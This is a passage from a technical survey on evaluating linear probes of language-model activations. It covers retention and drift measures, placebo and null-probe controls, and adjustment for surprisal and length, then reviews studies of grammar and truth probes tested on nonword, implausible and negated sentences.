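Let m₁(r) be the average score of the cooling sentences at level r of the substitution scale, and m₀(r) the average for the heating sentences. Let G be the gap between the two classes on the probe's ordinary held-out data, meaning the data that a researcher would normally use to report its accuracy. Two ratios can then summarise the response to an anomaly. They are illustrative rather than standard measures:

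retention at r = (m₁(r) − m₀(r)) / G

drift at r = (M(r) − M(ordinary)) / G

Here M(r) is the grand mean at level r, halfway between m₁(r) and m₀(r). A retention of 1 means the classes are as far apart as usual. A drift of −0.5 means the anomaly lowers the grand mean by half the usual gap between the classes.

In an invented example, Probe A is trained on ordinary sentences about cooling and heating. Probe B is trained on ordinary sentences about cooling but nonsensical ones about heating, such as "Someone heated a drink using yesterday". On each probe's own held-out data, scores average +2.0 for cooling sentences and −2.0 for heating sentences. G is therefore 4 for both probes, and they look equally good.

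On the crossed test set, Probe A scores ordinary cooling and heating sentences +2.0 and −2.0, and impossible ones +1.4 and −2.4. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.8, so retention is 0.95. The grand mean falls from 0 to −0.5, which gives a drift of −0.125. Probe A seems to track the concept and to be slightly sensitive to impossibility.

Probe B scores the ordinary sentences +2.0 and +1.8, and the impossible ones −0.8 and −1.0. The two scores in each pair differ by only 0.2, so retention is 0.05, while the grand mean falls from 1.9 to −0.9, giving a drift of −0.7. We would expect this from a probe that tracks coherence.

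Probe B's retention is already 0.05 for ordinary sentences, because its own data never included an ordinary heating sentence. G therefore has to come from the original held-out data. Dividing instead by 0.2, the gap between the ordinary sentences of the crossed set, would give Probe B a perfect retention of 1.

### What accuracy can hide

Accuracy at the original threshold does not separate the two kinds of change. The table adds two more invented probes, C and D, which also score ordinary cooling and heating sentences +2.0 and −2.0 on average. All the figures are for impossible sentences, assuming a threshold of zero and individual scores that vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.

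| Probe | Cooling / heating | Retention | Drift | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.95 | −0.125 | 96% | 1.00 |
| B | −0.8 / −1.0 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 53% | 0.56 |
| C | −0.5 / −4.5 | 1.00 | −0.625 | 65% | 1.00 |
| D | +0.4 / −0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 66% | 0.71 |

Probes C and D have almost the same accuracy for different reasons. Probe C still separates cooling from heating almost perfectly, but impossibility lowers all its scores, so most cooling sentences fall below the threshold. Accuracy doesn't show that this separation remains, while AUROC can miss the drop in scores. As Shire and Kim (2026) explain in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, even though it can move many inputs across a fixed threshold.

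Moving the threshold would fix Probe C but not Probe D. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a real case like Probe D, in which safety probes failed on new benchmarks. New thresholds brought the false alarm rate close to the 5% target, but the probes then flagged only 6.4% to 14.4% of the inputs they should have. Probes trained on the new benchmarks flagged 34.4% to 88.9%.

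Low retention without drift, as in Probe D, isn't good evidence that a probe tracks coherence. The model may encode cooling less clearly when the sentence is strange. Word associations can also cause this pattern, because at the impossible level the cooling sentences contain "fire" and the heating sentences contain "ice". Suppose the verb contributes +1.5 or −1.5 to the score, "ice" adds 0.5 and "fire" subtracts 0.5. The gap is then 4 for ordinary sentences but 2 for impossible ones, a retention of 0.5 with no drift, although coherence doesn't affect the score. If "yesterday" replaced "fire" and "ice", retention would be 0.75.

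### Null probes and placebo edits

A gap between two averages can arise by chance, especially in a small test set. One check is to repeatedly shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score the same test sentences. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reran its entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, on shuffled labels 200 times per layer. Lee shuffled labels only within each family of five related statements, so that every family still had one coherent member. None of the 1,999 shuffles matched the real accuracy at the best layer. For the cooling probe, comparing AUROCs is better than comparing retention, because G is close to zero for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

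Random directions are another useful comparison. In Yen's matched comparison of 108 sentences with 62 others, 95% of random directions in layer 28 had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The range was similarly wide at other layers, so the trained probe's 0.84 at layer 25 could easily have arisen by chance. Picking the best layer raises chance scores further. When Noël shuffled the labels behind several published directions, the best layer still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

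Like control tasks, these checks can't rule out a coherence probe. Any change of wording may also move the score a little, which a placebo edit can help measure. This edit should alter neither the concept nor the nuisance attribute. Klein, for example, replaced neutral words with synonyms. In the cooling sentences, the researcher can replace one ordinary instrument with another, such as "ice" with "a fridge", which changes about as much text as the anomalous substitutions do.

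The researcher should report the average size of the changes as well as the signed average. If half the placebo edits raise the score by 0.5 and half lower it by 0.5, the signed average is zero even though every edit moved the score by 0.5, so a change of that size in a single sentence is unremarkable. To compute an interval around retention or drift, the researcher should resample whole items rather than sentences, as Lu did with whole questions, because the 14 versions of an item are not independent.

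### Adjusting for surprisal and token count

Anomalous words are usually more surprising than ordinary ones, and nonwords usually have more tokens. A regression can estimate how much of the probe's response goes along with these differences:

score = b₀ + b₁C + b₂A + b₃CA + b₄ × surprisal + b₅ × tokens + item + error

C is ½ for cooling and −½ for heating, A is 0 for ordinary sentences and 1 for anomalous ones, and "item" is a separate baseline for each item. Without the surprisal and token terms, drift is b₂/G and retention is (b₁ + b₃)/G. For Probe A, b₁ is 4, b₂ is −0.5 and b₃ is −0.2. Reading researchers use similar models. For example, *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) predicts how long people look at a word from its surprisal, frequency and length, with separate baselines for each reader and word.

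Adjusting for length can change the conclusion. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), probes estimated how many propositions a text contains. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the correct number, higher than two of the three probes. After adjustment for token count, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while older formulas for counting propositions dropped to zero or below. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) instead removed prompt length from the activations, which lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.039, to 0.842.

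The adjustment needs sentences in which length and anomaly vary separately, which is another reason to include rare real words with as many tokens as the nonwords. Position can matter too. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), putting a subject three words away from its verb lowered a syntax probe's accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Surprisal is harder to handle, because an anomaly makes a word surprising. Suppose a probe's score falls by 0.3 for each bit of surprisal, and the anomalous instruments carry 8 more bits than the ordinary ones. The score then falls by 2.4, which is a drift of −0.6 when G is 4. Adjusting for surprisal brings the drift to zero, but the probe is still strongly contaminated, and the adjustment only identifies surprisal as the source.

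Surprisal is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause has its effect. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) gives the example of SARS-CoV-2, which kills people partly by lowering their blood oxygen. The virus's effect on mortality therefore looks much smaller if researchers control for blood oxygen and other such mechanisms. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and researchers should normally adjust for it. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that mediation and confounding can produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. Researchers therefore can't tell them apart from the data alone and have to rely on what they know about how the sentences came about.

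Adjustment can also remove some of the concept's own signal. Grammatical errors raise surprisal, so a grammar probe adjusted for surprisal loses some of its real signal. *The First Token Knows* (2026) found a similar problem with length. On one set of questions, a measure of a model's confidence had a correlation of −0.16 with the length of Llama's answers, but only −0.02 after controlling for correctness. Wrong answers were longer and less confident, so adjusting for length would have removed part of what the measure is meant to detect. On another set of questions, a correlation of about −0.18 remained after controlling for correctness.

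Drift and retention are therefore best reported without adjustment first, with adjusted values added to help explain them. Surprisal measures coherence imperfectly, so even after adjustment, an effect of coherence can be mistaken for an effect of the concept. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that adjusting for imperfectly measured covariates can produce very high false-positive rates, in some cases close to 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, so adding more sentences doesn't solve the problem.

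### Klein's comparison of equally accurate probes

Klein's study applies several of these ideas to many probes and shows how much one can miss by looking only at accuracy. It has four settings, each with a target concept and a nuisance attribute. In restaurant reviews, for example, the target is whether the writer liked the service and the nuisance is whether they liked the food.

The probes used activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at seven depths. Klein fitted 70 standard probes for each setting and model, using differences of means, logistic regression and partial least squares. The training samples had three levels of correlation between the target and the nuisance. At the highest level, 90% of the texts in one target class had one value of the nuisance, and 90% of those in the other class had the opposite value.

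The main measure, CF_N, comes from edits that change only the nuisance, such as rewriting the sentence about food:

CF_N = average change in the score / gap between the target classes

Klein measures the gap on texts where target and nuisance are uncorrelated. CF_N is positive when the score moves the way the training correlation would predict, and it is 0.8 for the contaminated score T + 0.8N. Drift is similar but uses the gap in the original held-out data. CF_N is unstable for a probe like B, whose gap nearly vanishes once the correlation is gone, so Klein analysed only probes with competitive accuracy.

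A second measure, Leak, needs no edits. Within each target class, Klein calculates how well the score predicts the nuisance:

Leak = average over the two classes of |AUROC for N − 0.5|

Leak is 0 for a score that depends only on the target T, and 0.5 for T + 0.8N, where N is the nuisance. Without noise, it would also be 0.5 for T + 0.01N, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Leak therefore detects dependence on the nuisance but doesn't measure how strong that dependence is.

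People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two other model instances judged the edits without knowing which text was the edited one. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that it left the target unchanged, made no other major change to the meaning and did not make the text less fluent. The judges also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list. The table shows CF_N after training at 90% correlation for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

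| Target | Nuisance | Edits (accepted) | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 (41%) | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 (93%) | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 1,427 (58%) | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 (68%) | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

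The best surgeon-nurse probes had an AUROC of 0.998, yet some of them were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. For comparison, placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap. Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so accuracy did not reliably predict sensitivity. A proper response to the target did not reliably predict it either. The most accurate restaurant probes all reacted strongly to edits of the service opinion, but their reactions to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

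The two product-review settings show that an attribute with no natural connection to the concept can contaminate a probe if the training data happen to link them. People use "I" and "my" about equally often in positive and negative reviews, whereas negation is more than twice as common in negative ones. But when both attributes had the same 90% correlation with the concept in the training samples, probes became more sensitive to the first person than to negation.

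When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the most accurate ones had CF_N values within 0.08 of zero in three of the settings. For restaurant reviews, the values still reached 0.28 in Qwen, where the directions for service and food overlap. Positive and negative changes in individual reviews partly cancelled in the signed average, so the median CF_N was 0.07 while the median size of the change was 0.25.

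Decorrelated training data aren't always available, so Klein also tried choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. The usual choice is the most accurate probe on development data. Klein also added probes fitted after removing the nuisance direction from the activations. Each cell below gives the average CF_N for Qwen and then Gemma, again at 90% correlation.

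| Nuisance | Most accurate | Best on disagreements | Best on disagreements, with nuisance removal available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

The probes in the last column lost at most 0.007 AUROC on average, which is small given the reduction. The method needs nuisance labels but no edited texts. Choosing the probe with the lowest Leak among highly accurate probes was less reliable and increased sensitivity to negation.

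The size of these effects depends on how good the edits are. Two other language models marked 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as wrong, for example because the edit had changed the opinion. Rewriting "not good" as "bad" removes a negation but may also make the criticism stronger.

Klein's edits are all meant to be natural text, and none tests an anomaly. The filter would reject many anomalous sentences because they are less fluent. To use the method with coherence as the nuisance variable, a researcher would have to drop the fluency requirement and ask the judges only whether "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" still reports cooling.

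## Grammar probes tested on meaningless sentences

Researchers have used anomalous sentences to test grammar probes more than any other kind of probe, because making a sentence meaningless usually doesn't change its grammatical labels. The results seem to conflict. In 2021, probes for sentence structure did much worse when nonwords replaced ordinary words, but the grammaticality probes that Li and Kim tested in 2026 lost only about one percentage point on implausible sentences. The experiments differed in their tasks, probes, models and kinds of nonsense, and studies published between them help show which of these differences matter.

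### Reading a tree from distances

Linguists often describe the structure of a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except the main one attaches to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" attaches to "was". "Store" attaches to "to", "to" attaches to "ran", and "ran" attaches to "chef". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was", and "store" is at distance 4, even though "store" comes right before "was" in the sentence.

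Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe multiplies each word's vector h by a matrix B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances d(i, j) in sentences that people have already parsed. It minimises

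Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|,

where the first sum runs over the sentences and n is the number of words in each.

Squared distances can match the number of links between words exactly. Suppose each link in the tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the two words it joins are one unit apart in that direction. Then "was" is 1 unit from "chef", and "store" is three perpendicular steps from "chef", a distance of √3. The step from "chef" to "was" is perpendicular to those three, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between "store" and "was" is 3 + 1 = 4, the number of links between them.

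The researcher turns the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance (a minimum spanning tree). The attachment score is the percentage of links that match the true tree. A second probe predicts how deep each word lies in the tree, which gives the links a direction. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and took this as evidence that the models implicitly encode whole trees. An accompanying article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, adds the caveat that a probe can show only that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract. The method is still in use, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also covers an extension, the Polar Probe, that predicts the direction and type of each link.

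A structural probe will get many grammatical links right in ordinary text even if its matrix only moves words with related meanings closer together. In "The chef chopped the onion", for example, "chopped" and "onion" are linked grammatically and also related in meaning.

### Nonwords in treebank sentences

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this shortcut by replacing words with nonwords. They added regular endings to nonwords from the ARC database that looked convincingly English, producing 1,361 word types in 2,377 forms. They put these into the test sentences of an English treebank, a collection of sentences with their dependency trees. Each nonword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so "enjoyed" could become "povicated", while function words such as "the" stayed. The trees didn't change, so a probe that used only structure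 should have done as well as before.

They trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on ordinary sentences. The models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe, which *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) introduced to this field, computes distances with the same formula but is trained to produce the correct minimum spanning tree rather than the correct distances. They scored it by the percentage of correct links.

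The perceptron probe's scores fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and word positions.

The structural probe's performance fell less than the percentages suggest. With nonwords, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%, and RoBERTa's by 77%. The baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most frequent links in the training data, so nonwords don't change its score. BERT's lead went from 0.078 to 0.037, so its correlation fell by only 0.041. The percentage is large because the baseline was already nearly as good as BERT. GPT-2 scored 0.580 with nonwords, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next one.

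Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that results from these probes shouldn't be used as evidence about syntax, because the probes don't isolate it. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, since the fault may lie in the probes, which were trained on ordinary text, where meaning helps. The activations might contain enough structure for a different probe to succeed without relying on meaning. Training the probes on nonword sentences as well would be a fairer test, but the study didn't have enough nonwords for that.

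They add that even a near-perfect score on nonwords wouldn't demonstrate a deep knowledge of syntax, because trees without directions or labels are a very simplified version of it. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible such trees, some much more common than others, compared with over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

### When the onion chops the chef

Nonwords are unlike anything in the model's training data, an objection discussed in a later section. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) avoids them by using ordinary words in unexpected roles. The paper tests whether a probe that distinguishes subjects from objects relies on the sentence or only on the noun. The noun alone can suggest the role, because "chef" is a likely subject and "onion" is a likely object.

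They trained a probe, a small neural network with 64 hidden units, for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from treebanks. They trained another probe on the models' static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. They called a noun prototypical if this probe guessed its role correctly, and non-prototypical otherwise.

Probe accuracy on prototypical nouns was high at every layer. On non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role that the word alone would suggest, and probes became accurate only in the later layers. The low early accuracy follows partly from the definition, since a non-prototypical noun is one that the static probe gets wrong, but the later improvement shows that the model gradually adds information from the context. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so the average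 accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and hides this improvement.

The context could still have helped through the other words rather than the grammar. A second test therefore swapped the subject and object of real sentences, turning "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe that relies on plausibility will label "chef" the subject in both. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. The same probe might have failed in an early layer and passed in a late one, so a result from one layer doesn't apply to the whole model.

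A probe could also pass by learning that subjects come early in English sentences. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving each at most two places. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance, so a noun's rough position isn't enough to pass. However, the shuffling also weakens the position cue it is meant to preserve. "Onion" and "chef" are only three places apart in the example, so moving each of them two places can reverse their order.

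### Real words that don't belong together

Another way to avoid nonwords is to replace all the content words with unrelated real ones. The difficulty is keeping the sentence grammatical. "Slept" and "devoured" are both past-tense verbs, but only "devoured" can take "the pizza" as its object.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by requiring each new word to have appeared elsewhere in the treebank with the same kinds of links. It also added rules for details such as changing "an" to "a". English raters judged 78% of the resulting sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that matched only parts of speech and word forms.

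With these sentences, attachment scores in English fell by only 3.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. The largest fall in the five languages Arps and colleagues tested was 12.6 points, for Arabic in mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The ungrammatical sentences may account for part of these falls. When the researchers ignored the links and chose replacements mainly by part of speech, the probes did worse, although the sentences were nonsensical either way.

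In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, a University of Maryland paper, Chervenak found a much larger effect with real words. Chervenak turned sentences like "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" into ones like "The desk considered the sincerest airplane" by replacing words with others of the same detailed grammatical category. From ten candidates for each sentence, Chervenak chose the one whose words were least associated in the corpus, and discarded it if an automatic parser gave it a different structure from the original.

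On 500 of these sentences, the attachment score of Hewitt and Manning's own BERT probe fell from 76.4% to 52.4%. Two people who knew how to diagram sentences compared 80 of the pairs and agreed that 68 had matching structures. For those 68, the score fell from 78.2% to 56.6%, so faulty replacements don't explain most of the drop. The score fell more for links between two content words than for links between a content word and a function word, as we would expect if the probe used meaning. But it also fell for links to determiners such as "a", which is harder to explain this way.

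| Study | Replacement words | Probe and model | Ordinary | Anomalous | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell | Nonwords | Perceptron probe, BERT | 78.9% | 67.1% | 11.8 |
| Arps and colleagues | Real words with the same kinds of links | DepProbe, multilingual BERT | 74.2% | 70.4% | 3.8 |
| Arps and colleagues | Real words with the same kinds of links | DepProbe, RoBERTa | 70.9% | 67.3% | 3.6 |
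| Chervenak | Real words chosen to be unrelated | Structural probe, BERT | 76.4% | 52.4% | 24.0 |

(DepProbe predicts the direction and type of each link as well, so its scores are for a harder task.)

Chervenak compares the first and last rows and concludes that the original probe depends heavily on semantic relations between real words. These rows aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from the perceptron probe and a different treebank. Chervenak's selection method probably also favours rare words, since two rare words will seldom occur together. Some of the 24 points may therefore be due to unfamiliar words.

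In the table, models of the same generation lost 4 to 24 points, depending on the probe and on how researchers chose the words. "Anomalous but grammatical" is therefore too vague a description of a test set. The table doesn't show whether real words disrupt a probe more or less than nonwords do.

### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim tested for a simpler property, whether a sentence is grammatical. They used mass-mean probes on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

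Li and Kim trained the first probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A probe again succeeds if it beats probes trained on shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 points. The share of datasets on which the probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

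Next, they trained a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. On average, 55.9% of these combinations succeeded. The success rate fell by only about 2 percentage points when they left out combinations in which both datasets concerned the same type of rule. A probe trained on pronouns, for example, often works on verb agreement. This is good evidence that the probes don't just recognise one kind of error.

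A probe could count as successful without being very accurate, though. In the five strongest models, successful English probes had an average accuracy of 66.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and Kim deliberately used a simple probe and didn't look for the best layer, so the models may encode grammaticality more clearly than this accuracy suggests.

### Training against probability

The probes might be detecting how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so Li and Kim tested this by reversing that correlation in the training data. They took their grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. A probe that learns from these examples to treat improbable sentences as grammatical should do badly on ordinary test data.

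Accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most 3.19 points in any model. Strengthening the usual correlation instead lowered accuracy by up to 2.61 points. Nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still succeeded, except in the smallest models.

This rules out string probability as the main explanation. But the results for modal difference vectors showed that controlling for probability doesn't control for coherence, so Li and Kim also tested implausible sentences directly.

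### Grammaticality in implausible sentences

The benchmark for this test, SCaMP, has a plausible and an implausible version of each dataset. Every sentence in the implausible version, grammatical or not, breaks a selectional restriction. A probe that detects anomalies of any kind should therefore classify all of these sentences as ungrammatical and get about half of them right.

The probes, trained only on plausible sentences, lost an average of 1.06 points on implausible ones. The averages for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. Of the probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset, 90.2% also succeeded on the implausible version.

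The 1.06-point drop is small, but it matters more for probes with a smaller lead over guessing. It is about 6% of the lead for a probe with 66.6% accuracy and about a fifth for one with 55%. The test also provides little evidence about drift, because Li and Kim centre the activations by subtracting an average before scoring them. If they computed this average separately for the implausible sentences, centring would have removed any uniform fall in the scores before accuracy was measured. It would help to know whether a grammatical but implausible sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical but plausible one.

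### How much acceptability is left in the probe

Li and Kim also tested whether grammar probes work on contrasts unrelated to grammar. The 26 datasets covered the plausibility of events, the truth of statements, and ratings such as how easy a sentence is to picture. Only 11.2% of the combinations of probe and dataset succeeded. Probes trained on these contrasts succeeded on grammar datasets 11.5% of the time. Like the 55.9% within grammar, both figures are shares of successful probes, not accuracies.

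A pure grammar probe should almost never succeed on these datasets, so 11% is low but not negligible. The successes were concentrated in a few datasets, so an average over all 26 understates the problem for some kinds of contrast.

The overlap could mean that the probes really measure acceptability, with grammaticality as just one part of it. To find out, Li and Kim removed the shared part from each probe. They call this boundary tilting, because changing the probe's direction tilts the boundary between the two classes. If θ is the direction of the grammar probe and φ is the direction of another contrast, the new direction is

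θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ.

This subtracts the part of θ that points along φ. If θ = u + 0.3v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors for grammaticality and plausibility, and φ = v, then θ·φ = 0.3 and θ′ = u. The probe loses its sensitivity to plausibility and keeps all its sensitivity to grammar. If θ had pointed almost entirely along φ, the subtraction would have left little of θ to classify with.

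In one version, φ was the average direction of all 26 contrasts. Averaging might dilute a signal that only a few contrasts share, so in another version φ was the single contrast most similar to the grammar probe. Removing either direction made little difference to accuracy or success. To check that the method can impair a probe, Li and Kim also removed the average direction of 26 other grammar probes, and the tilted probes could no longer detect grammaticality.

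They conclude that the probes pick up both grammaticality and acceptability, but mostly grammaticality. The experiments support this, although tilting removes only one direction at a time, and the evidence suggests that anomaly is represented along several overlapping directions. A probe could therefore lose its overlap with the average contrast and still be sensitive to, say, inanimate agents.

### Corrupted text and separated meanings

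A probe can also learn grammaticality from much messier data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* started with 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and created ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. "She bursts into tears and walks away" became "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". These edits damage the meaning as well as the grammar, so the probe could easily have learned to detect coherence instead.

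In all six models tested, the grammar probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical BLiMP sentences better than string probability did. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for probability. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability did better. A grammar probe ought to do badly on these pairs, because both sentences are grammatical. But a probe can do worse than probability and still perform above chance, so this one may still have some sensitivity to plausibility.

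The probe could have used probability, because the activations encode much of it. A linear regression on the last token's vector explained 51% to 68% of the variation in average log-probability per token. Yet on BLiMP, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and this measure was only 0.23 to 0.31.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They tried to remove meaning directly from the activations instead of using anomalous sentences. They estimated a vector for a sentence's meaning by averaging the activations for its translations into six languages, and a vector for its syntax by averaging the activations for other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then subtracted the part of the original sentence's activations that lay along one vector or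 the other.

| Removed from the activations | Identifying the sequence of parts of speech | Finding the right paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing the meaning didn't affect the syntax probe at all. This fits with Li and Kim's results, since a probe can ignore implausibility more easily if the model keeps syntax and meaning apart. But the separation is incomplete, because after the meaning was supposedly removed, the model's activations could still be used to find the right paraphrase two thirds of the time. A probe could have used the meaning that remained. On another measure, which compares the nearest neighbours of sentences, removing syntax did weaken the similarity between paraphrases. A sequence of parts of speech is also a much simpler target than a dependency tree.

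### Why the results of 2021 and 2026 differ

Although most of Li and Kim's 25 models are much newer than BERT, better models alone don't explain the difference in results, because GPT-2 Large looked fragile in one study and robust in the other. In Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's 2021 test, its structural probe did slightly worse than linking neighbouring words. In Li and Kim's 2026 test, implausibility lowered no model's grammaticality probe scores by more than 4.34 points on average.

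The training data probably matter more. In a treebank, linked words are often related in meaning, so a structural probe can reduce its training loss by using that relation. In most grammaticality datasets, the two sentences of a pair share nearly all their words and describe nearly the same event. Coherence is then almost balanced between the classes, so it mostly cancels when a mass-mean probe subtracts one class mean from the other. Li and Kim's small drop is partly a result of this matching, and a probe trained on less balanced sentences might not do as well.

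The type of probe adds to this difference. A structural probe fits a whole matrix to reduce the error, so it will use any cue that helps. A mass-mean probe has no such fitting step. It is also less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

The tasks also depend on meaning to different degrees. Many grammatical errors are visible in endings and function words, which are still present in nonsense sentences. "The theorems buys a lamp" has the same agreement error as "The nurses buys a lamp". To build a tree, a probe has to place every word, and sometimes only the meaning determines where a phrase belongs. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the final phrase modifies "ate", but in "I liked the twist in the plot", which has the same sequence of parts of speech, it modifies "twist". If nonwords replace the nouns and verbs, nothing in the sentence distinguishes the two structures.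 Even a person would have to guess, so some of the 15.4 points may reflect missing information rather than a weakness of the probe.

Nonwords also remove some of the grammar. Anyone who knows "devour" knows that it takes an object, but the ending of "povicated" shows only that it is probably a verb, not whether it takes an object, a clause or nothing. A sentence that breaks selectional restrictions, such as "The lamp devoured the theorem", keeps this information because it still has a familiar verb with the usual number of arguments. Arps and colleagues preserved these patterns and found small losses, which suggests that keeping this information matters, although Chervenak also matched grammatical categories closely and found a large loss.

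Running both kinds of probe on the same models, with nonword and implausible versions of the same sentences, could distinguish between these explanations. Li and Kim plan to do part of this experiment by putting nonwords into both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and testing whether their probes can still distinguish the two.

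## Truth probes tested on unlikely, invented and meaningless statements

Li and Kim's grammar probes rarely worked on unrelated contrasts such as true and false statements, so their insensitivity to implausibility is weak evidence of how a truth probe will behave. Truth is also harder to test than grammar, because a substitution that makes a statement strange often makes it false as well, or neither true nor false. Researchers have therefore looked for material in which the true statements are not simply the more probable ones.

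### A probe trained on likelihood alone

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset to test whether truth probes measure the likelihood of text instead of its truth. It contains 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on these endings can learn likelihood but has no true and false claims to learn from. If truth probes measure likelihood, this probe should classify true and false statements about as well as they do.

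It did worse, failing on negated statements and doing poorly on number comparisons, where truth and likelihood are almost uncorrelated. By contrast, probes trained only on number comparisons were at least 92% accurate on statements about Spanish-English translation.

This is good evidence that truth probes don't measure likelihood alone. They could still measure a mixture of truth and likelihood, because a probe that scores T + 0.8N would also beat a pure likelihood probe on these datasets. The test also covers only mildly odd statements, since a model's 100th most likely word may still make sense.

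*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reused the dataset with Llama-3.1-8B to compare mass-mean probes on ordinary activations with probes on centroids, which are vectors derived from one component of a layer. The centroid probes transferred better from likelihood to truth, and the paper concludes that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But the better transfer could also mean that centroids mix likelihood and truth more than activations do.

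### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested a type of truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published that year. These probes are small neural networks trained on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA-30B and found that they generally did well on a subject left out of training. But five of the six probes did worse than guessing on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

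The probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts when the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about companies.

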